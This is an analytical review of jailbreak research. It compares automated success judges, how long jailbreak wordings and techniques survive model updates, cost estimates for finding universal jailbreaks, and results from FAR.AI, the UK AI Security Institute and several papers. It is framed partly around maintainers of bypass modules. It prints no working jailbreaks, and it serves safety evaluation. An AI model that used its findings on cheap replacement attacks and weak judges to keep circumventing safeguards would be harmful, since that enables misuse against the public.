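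By the paper's percentages, 73 of the 330 answers met this standard. The table gives counts calculated the same way for four automated judges: JailMeter and the judges from three public benchmarks.

| Judge | Answers marked as successes | Marked wrongly | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 305 | 233 | 1 |
| HarmBench | 112 | 53 | 14 |
| JailMeter | 74 | 5 | 4 |
| StrongREJECT | 26 | 8 | 52 |

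Almost the same set of answers gives an attack success rate of 92% with one judge and 8% with another, although the StrongREJECT row seems to cover only 314 of the answers. JailbreakRadar's judge tends to count any affirmative answer as a success, while StrongREJECT's requires an answer to be convincing and specific.

JailMeter tries to remove the material that confuses other judges, such as the role-play or computer code in which a jailbreak wraps the answer. It splits the answer into pieces and selects those relevant to the original question. It then scores the selection from 0 to 1 for relevance, r, and conciseness, c, and combines the scores:

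$$\text{quality} = r - \beta(1 - c)$$

The constant β sets how heavily irrelevant material counts against the selection. JailMeter revises the selection until its quality stops improving. The final step checks only the selected pieces to see whether they answer the question. Accuracy was 97.3% with the whole procedure and 87.9% with only the final step.

Huang and colleagues chose their own definition of success and tested judges that others had built for different definitions, which partly explains JailMeter's lead. The set also leaves out the easy cases, and the judges would agree more often on a normal mix of answers and refusals. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the success rates from automated judges differed from the human figure by 0.34 to 11.66 percentage points. Even a small difference can hide many mistakes, because false alarms and misses cancel out in the total.

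Changing the model behind a judge can make it less accurate, which may be Huang and colleagues' most important result for a study that runs for months. JailMeter's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.2% when they replaced GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o. With GPT-5.1, StrongREJECT's judge no longer found any of the real successes. A tester who upgraded the judge halfway through a study could therefore make every bypass appear to stop working on the same day. Testers can avoid this by keeping all the answers and rescoring the old ones if the judge has to change.

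### Harmful answers that are no use

Some jailbreak methods rewrite the request so heavily that the model complies but answers a different question, which gives the attacker nothing useful. Huang and colleagues found that several of these methods did much worse under their definition of success than in the papers that introduced them, because their definition excludes off-target answers.

A complete, relevant answer can still be wrong. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific enough for an expert to check, but didn't check whether they were accurate. They cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made models less capable, and newer work in which this loss disappears as models improve. If the newer work is right, developers of the most capable models can't rely on jailbreaks to make the answers worse.

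The accuracy of a model's answers matters when measuring a bypass's lifetime, because a patch might make the answers much worse without making the model refuse. A study that recorded only compliance would count the bypass as still working, even though it was no longer useful to an attacker. Testers can detect this by adding tasks whose results they can verify, as OpenAI did with its jailbroken GPT-5.6.

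### Static and adaptive tests

A static test is the natural way to measure how long a particular wording works. It tends to underestimate how long a technique works, because attackers usually change text that stops working. An adaptive test allows such changes, and its result depends on how much time, money and skill the tester is allowed to use.

The line between static and adaptive attacks isn't always obvious. Timm and colleagues count an attack as static if a language model rewrites it once without seeing the target's answer, or if it sends a follow-up message written in advance. They count it as adaptive (their term is "dynamic") if it repeatedly queries the target and changes in response. They left adaptive attacks out of their leaderboard because of the cost, although they expect these attacks to do better against the most robust models.

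Average token use against one small Llama model ranged from about 900 to 444,000 across the 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues tested. The attack that used the fewest tokens fills in a fixed template, and the one that used the most runs a long search for a prompt that works. A limit of 50,000 tokens per check would allow the first but not the second, so two properly run adaptive tests with different limits could report very different lifetimes for the same technique.

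An adaptive tester may also switch from one technique to another without noticing. If the original method splits a request into parts and the version that works three months later relies on false authority, the original technique has stopped working and the tester has found a replacement. MLCommons' rule that each attack belongs to one category helps catch this, as long as whoever classifies the final version doesn't know which result the tester hopes for.

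A good study would run both tests at every check. Suppose the old text fails after a month, but a tester with a fixed budget of ten hours can restore the technique until the fifth month. The study would then report a lifetime of one month for the wording and five for the technique. A maintained module's lifetime would probably be closer to the second figure, because its maintainer does the same kind of work between releases.

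### The cost of finding a replacement

A patch does little against a maintained module if the maintainer can find another jailbreak in an afternoon. Timm and colleagues estimate how much effort it takes to find one. They imagine an attacker who tries candidates from a pool in random order, testing each on eight harmful requests. A candidate that works on at least half of them goes on to a longer test, which brings the total to 103 requests. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes this test at the 75% threshold. With 103 requests, a success rate of 75% can be distinguished from one of 85% with reasonable confidence.

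The expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s(103 - 8)\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R$$

c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that should pass the short test, and N is the number of candidates in the pool. W is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both tests, which is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. R corrects for near-duplicates and is at least 1.

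Suppose, using invented values, that an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of candidates pass the short test, and a pool of 1,000 contains about 20 universal jailbreaks, all quite different. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and works through about 50 candidates, for a cost of about $44. When Timm and colleagues removed the short test, the typical cost estimate rose about sixfold for Grok 4.5 and eightfold for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

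R is the number of candidate jailbreaks divided by the effective number of distinct ones, which is calculated from how much the building blocks of each pair overlap. Ten equally good jailbreaks count as ten if they share no blocks, and as one if they are identical. If they form two groups of five identical jailbreaks, and the groups share no blocks, they count as two, so R is 5.

This correction doesn't quite fit the attacker they describe. Someone who draws candidates at random will find the first working one equally soon whether or not the others resemble it. The effective number makes more sense as a measure of what remains after a patch. In the earlier example of a module with ten techniques and two weaknesses, an effective number of two gives the correct chance of survival, 23.4%. But shared building blocks are only a rough guide to shared weaknesses, since two techniques with nothing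 visible in common may exploit the same flaw in a filter.

If a search finds no universal jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with about 3, using the rule of three. By this rule, after 1,000 failures and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand candidates work. With the invented prices above and no candidate passing the short test, the cost would be at least 8 × (1,000/3) × $0.05, or about $133. The leaderboard's figure of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is based on the same reasoning.

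A search that finds nothing is thus another censored case, and it gives only a lower limit on the average cost of a random search through this pool with FAR.AI's tools. A lucky attacker could spend less. So could an expert, since combinations that an expert chose worked far more often than random ones on the two weaker models.

Repeating the cost estimate after every patch would measure how expensive it is to replace a blocked technique, which survival curves leave out. Suppose two developers each block a module's current technique within a month, and finding a replacement costs $40 against one developer's model and $10,000 against the other's. The survival curves for the old technique could be identical, but only the second developer has made the module expensive to maintain.

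## What tests across model versions have found

Tests across model versions have produced conflicting results on whether refusals are getting stronger. Some show steady gains, while others show a new model giving in to attacks that the previous one refused. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers kept the same between versions. They may replay the exact text of an attack, use the same technique to write new text, or measure how much effort it takes to find any attack that works.

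### How long prompts stay online

*Do Anything Now*, an early study by Shen and colleagues of jailbreak prompts from 2022 and 2023, found that one prompt stayed online for 240 days. This figure doesn't measure how long a developer took to patch the prompt.

How long a jailbreak prompt stays online can be very different from how long it works. Suppose someone posts a prompt on 1 January, the developer blocks it on 1 March, and the page is still up on 29 August. The prompt has been online for 240 days but worked for only 59. A website may also delete a prompt within a week while private copies keep working for a year. Time online is a reasonable measure of how long strangers could find a prompt, but not of how long it worked.

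The study's success rates are also hard to compare with newer ones, because differences between rates from 2023 and 2026 may mostly reflect how success was judged. The study used a language model to judge whether an answer replied directly to the harmful request. Huang and colleagues ran that judge, using GPT-4o mini, on the difficult cases they used to test JailMeter, and it found none of the real successes. This doesn't discredit the original results, because they tested the judge with a different underlying model and on attacks it wasn't designed for.

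### Upgrades of GPT, Llama and Qwen

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, compared how well successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models resist jailbreaks. They began the work in 2023 and later extended it to newer models. They used three automated methods. One randomly changes human-written templates, another has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt, and the third explores several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers ran each test three times. Because the methods produce new prompts and use the target's answers to improve them, the study mostly tracks techniques rather than fixed prompts.

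The researchers report the refusal rate on clean prompts, C, the refusal rate under attack, R, and the relative drop between them:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{C - R}{C}$$

A newer model can refuse more often than its predecessor, both on clean prompts and under attack, and still show a larger drop. Suppose an old model refuses 50% of clean prompts and 40% under attack, while its successor refuses 95% and 60%. The drop is 37% for the successor and 20% for the old model. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. R is therefore the better measure of whether a bypass still works.

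Newer GPT models did not always refuse more. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best, and its January 2024 replacement was weaker. Of the GPT-4 versions, the January 2024 one refused most often under all three attacks, but the April 2024 version that followed had the lowest refusal rate against the template method. GPT-4o improved more consistently, and its latest version generally resisted best. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's improvement to the attention jailbreaks received in 2024, which they think made it inevitable that OpenAI would train against them.

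A reversal like the one in GPT-3.5 can help bypass modules without any work by their maintainers. A technique that had stopped working in November could have started working again in January, so testers would have needed to keep checking it even after concluding that it no longer worked.

Results for the open-weight models were also mixed. The newest 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused more than its predecessors, both with and without an attack. At 32 billion parameters, the newest model refused the most prompts without an attack but did worse than its predecessors under attack. At 72 billion, the newer model was no safer under attack.

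The Llama results are hard to interpret. By the study's measure, the first-generation models refused nearly all clean prompts, although Meta released them without refusal training. They probably often failed to give a usable answer, which the judge counted as a refusal. If so, some of the apparent decline in refusals among later Llama models reflects a better ability to answer, and a comparison between the first and third generations is weak evidence of whether Meta's safety training got worse.

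Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024. They didn't have time to run every attack that often, so the weekly tests covered only adversarial text that makes a model misclassify a sentence. These tests therefore can't show when any jailbreak stopped working. They did show a sudden change in GPT-3.5 in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer version. Anyone using that name, including users of bypass modules, got a different model without changing a setting.

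To look for a cause of the reversals, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then resisted all three jailbreak methods better but did worse on three classification tasks. A developer that sees performance on ordinary tasks fall may relax the safety training in the next version, which would produce a reversal. That could explain what happened to GPT-3.5, but it is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't published its training details.

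### Eleven methods on twelve models

Huang and colleagues found a much steadier trend when they ran 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the decline was particularly clear within a model family.

The researchers describe a single set of 660 prompts. If they sent the same prompts to every model, as seems likely, the test mostly measures how models respond to those particular wordings. The methods were also public, so developers could train later models on them. Learning from published jailbreaks would produce a steady decline in success rates, so the decline doesn't show that new methods have become harder to find.

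The judge was a smaller version of JailMeter, which the researchers trained to reproduce the full system's verdicts at lower cost. Its percentages on their 330 difficult answers imply that it found 66 of the 73 real successes and raised 9 false alarms. That is good, but all 330 answers came from GPT-4o mini, and the answers to harmful requests in the judge's training data came only from that model and a small Llama 2 model. Newer models may phrase harmful answers differently. If the judge misses more of those answers, the decline will look steeper than it is.

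Smaller models sometimes had lower jailbreak success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow the jailbreak's instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. A low success rate for an old, weak model is therefore poor evidence that its refusals were strong. The overall decline in success rates is also a little more impressive because newer models are usually better at following instructions, so they can be jailbroken in more ways.

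### Old and new attacks on four generations of Gemma

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) tested both old attack text and new attacks on the same four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The models date from 2024 to 2026 and have 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters.

For each model generation, an automated search tried combinations of six strategies, such as role-play, with six encoding options and seven categories of harm from the HarmBench benchmark. It saved the best attack for each combination and used the saved attacks to produce new ones. Each search ran for 200 rounds of 50 attempts, and Mitra ran it three times per model with different random seeds. Mitra then replayed the saved attacks, unchanged, against the other three generations.

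In the new searches, the average success rate was 59.4% for Gemma 1. The table shows what happened afterwards.

| Model | All categories | Harassment | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 45.5% | 22.2% | 72.2% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 28.7% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 1.9% | 48.1% | 76.9% |

Gemma 4 was the most resistant model overall, but attacks seeking misinformation succeeded far more often on it than on Gemma 2, two generations earlier. A module specialising in misinformation would have become much more useful even as the family's average resistance improved.

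The attacks found by searching against Gemma 3 succeeded 68.7% of the time on that model and 14.0% when replayed on Gemma 4, so at most about a fifth of those that had worked still did. A new search against Gemma 4, using the same strategies and encodings, reached 33.9%. Replaying the old attacks alone would therefore have measured less than half the success rate available to an attacker who searched again. This is some of the best evidence that a technique can keep working after most of its original wordings fail, although it concerns a new generation of the model rather than a patch.

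Replayed attacks from the other generations worked on Gemma 3 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about 49% to 52% for replays against Gemma 1. Mitra argues that the replays also confirm Gemma 3's weakness and calls it the easiest target, but by the paper's own figures Gemma 1 was easier. Gemma 3 was still much easier to attack than Gemma 4.

More seriously, most of the measured success didn't need a jailbreak. When Mitra sent 400 HarmBench requests without any evolved attack, success rates were only 7 to 14 percentage points lower than after the search. Gemma 3 therefore complied with between 55% and 62% of the plain requests, by the judge's count. The plain requests also showed the same up-and-down pattern, so the reversal was mainly in how often the model refused at all. This contradicts the paper's claim that static benchmarks can't detect the reversal.

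The judge was also weak. Mitra used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and had the 70-billion-parameter version check 52 answers. The two agreed on 96.2% of refusals but barely agreed on which answers were harmful (kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller judge marked every copyright answer in the check as harmful, and the larger one marked half. A constant bias in the judge would not produce a 70-point jump in misinformation between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but the judge may also react to differences in how the models write.

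Three searches per model are too few for precise results. For cybercrime on Gemma 4, the three success rates were 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7%, so the average of 48.1% is very imprecise. Neither of Mitra's significance tests deserves much weight either. Mitra reports that the overall rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 was statistically significant (p = 0.030) but that the larger fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was not, even though the published averages and spreads imply a p-value below 0.03 for the fall in an ordinary paired t-test.

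Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did much better, so image input alone isn't enough to cause the problem. The models also grew with each generation, and Google may have changed its training data or methods, so the study can't separate these explanations.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Results on attack time are more encouraging. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, expert testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Each jailbreak made its model comply with a high proportion of requests for help with biological misuse. The testers broke the first model with a publicly known attack, but had to develop a new one for the second.

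The institute describes this as a roughly fortyfold difference in effort. The figures measure how long an expert starting from public knowledge took to break each model, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. For the maintainer of a bypass module, who can also use what other people publish, this is more relevant than a comparison of how long each attack took to invent.

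The institute doesn't name the models or say that one succeeded the other. They may come from different companies, in which case part of the difference in results is due to the developers rather than the release dates.

One search is also a very small sample. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every hour of work, a single seven-hour search would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. Even two hours is much longer than 10 minutes, so the improvement is probably real, but the factor of forty is not a reliable estimate of its size.

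In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work, Davies (2025) called attack time "a pretty rough metric". He explained that his team at the institute had kept developing more sophisticated attacks as defences improved. If the testers were better by the time they attacked the second model, the seven-hour figure understates how much harder that model was to break.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended domains, but the added protection doesn't carry over to others. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The UK AI Security Institute also found that open-weight models took much less time to break than well-defended hosted ones, and that letting customers fine-tune a hosted model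 may introduce new weaknesses.

The institute also warns that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether the information a model gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar jailbreak. That estimate wouldn't apply to a novice who installs an expert's jailbreak as a module.

The institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and its later jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 show that an expert could still find a universal jailbreak in less than a day. They can't be used to extend the comparison above to 2026, because they were for cyber misuse and the GPT-5.6 testers had unusual access to the safeguards.

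### FAR.AI's tests in July 2026

Timm and colleagues measured effort in dollars. They ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known techniques against each model and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber misuse.

One experienced tester chose the 500 expert-guided combinations, dividing them evenly among 23 core strategies and adding techniques that had worked before. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half moved on to 24 different requests, and those that again worked on half moved on to the full set of 72. Half of that set were technical requests that are harmful in themselves, and half stated a harmful aim more openly, so a jailbreak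 that worked on only one kind could not reach 75%.

The table gives two cost estimates for random search. The first is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The second is what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one jailbreak in a single domain, based on the cost formula described earlier.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided | Average cost per jailbreak found | Cost to find one in a given domain |
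|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206, but none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581, but none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, uses the lower cost estimates, such as $24 for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyber misuse, compared with $206 under the second method. It also says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 works in every domain, but the full results include no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. Both methods rank the models in the same order, and that ranking is much more reliable than any of the cost estimates.

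Expert-guided combinations produced universal jailbreaks much more often than random ones on the weaker models: 77% compared with 6.3% for Grok 4.5, and 46% compared with 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two sets had nearly the same pattern of success across ten pairs of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. This fits the idea that many wordings depend on a few weaknesses, though both sets used the same building blocks and a new technique might expose others.

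Results were also mixed between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had similar or higher numbers, and random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall.

The number of biology jailbreaks that passed the 75% threshold fell from 10 against Grok 4.3 to 0 against Grok 4.5, but the improvement in refusals is less certain than those counts suggest. The automated judge missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67% and fail. Ten jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 still passed, so the misses can't have been entirely random. But the researchers measured the judge's errors on earlier models, not Grok 4.5, so a change in how Grok writes its answers could have contributed to the drop.

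The tests found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and none for the newer Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results therefore can't show whether either company's models improved. Once a model has no universal jailbreaks in a fixed set of attacks, the same set can detect a later decline in resistance but not an improvement.

A result of zero in FAR.AI's test is also weak evidence that an expert would find no working jailbreak. The UK institute's testers broke the safeguards on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though they had more access than FAR.AI and may have faced different versions. They could also invent new attacks and adapt them, whereas FAR.AI tested a fixed set of 1,500 combinations.

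FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as companies release new flagship models. The July results don't cover later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and a new model may score differently from its predecessor, as happened with Grok.

### Why some results improve steadily and others reverse

The results fit together better once they are sorted by what each test tracks.

| Test | What stays the same | What it tracks | Result |
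|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A prompt's text | How long a wording stays available | 240 days online |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 published methods, probably with fixed prompts | Mostly wording | Steady gains |
| Mitra, replays | Attack texts | Wording | Large gain from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 |
| Mitra, new searches | Strategies and search method | Technique | Reversal, then recovery |
| Liu and colleagues | Three automated methods | Technique | Gains and reversals |
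| Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.3 and 4.5 | Combinations of known techniques | Mostly wording | Gain in biology, none elsewhere |
| UK AI Security Institute | The goal of finding a universal jailbreak | Effort to find a bypass | Large gain in biology |
| Timm and colleagues, cost | The set of attacks and the way of searching it | Effort to find a bypass | One date only |

Tests that reuse old jailbreak prompts tend to show progress, because the prompts are public or were designed for an earlier model, and developers can train on them. Developers can't train in advance on the prompts a new search finds, so a new search is more likely to show that a newer model is easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Mitra's results for Gemma 4 show how much the two kinds of test can differ. There are exceptions, however, as Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in most domains even against adapted versions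 of public techniques.

A model can also improve on average while becoming easier to misuse for one purpose, for instance if its developer concentrates on biological weapons and leaves defenses against fraud or misinformation almost unchanged. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, Mitra's overall success rate fell, but its success rate for misinformation more than doubled. Huang and colleagues used six categories of harm but describe only the overall trend, which could hide a similar reversal.

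Greater ability can also look like weaker refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model goes along with 60% of jailbreaks but gives a complete answer in only half of those cases, for a success rate of 30%. Its successor goes along with 40% and gives a complete answer in 90% of those cases, for a success rate of 36%. The new model refuses more often but is more useful to an attacker. It would therefore score as safer than the old model if the judge looked only for refusals, and as less safe if the judge counted only complete answers as successful jailbreaks.

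The remaining differences probably depend on how much each company invests in safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a more capable model is not necessarily better at refusing. The institute attributes the gains in biology to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues similarly note that the companies behind the two strongest models in their test had been working on layered defences for more than a year. If investment explains the differences, resistance should improve steadily where a company keeps investing and decline where it changes a model without giving its safeguards the same attention.

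None of these studies followed a maintained agent module before and after patches with known dates. They compared whole model versions, and a company may have changed the training data, size and safeguards together, so the results can't show what any single patch did. Timm and colleagues tested models through a chat interface without an agent framework. The people who wrote the attacks in these studies were not repairing a product for users. Mitra's new searches come closest to that work, but they ran against open-weight models that nobody was patching in response.
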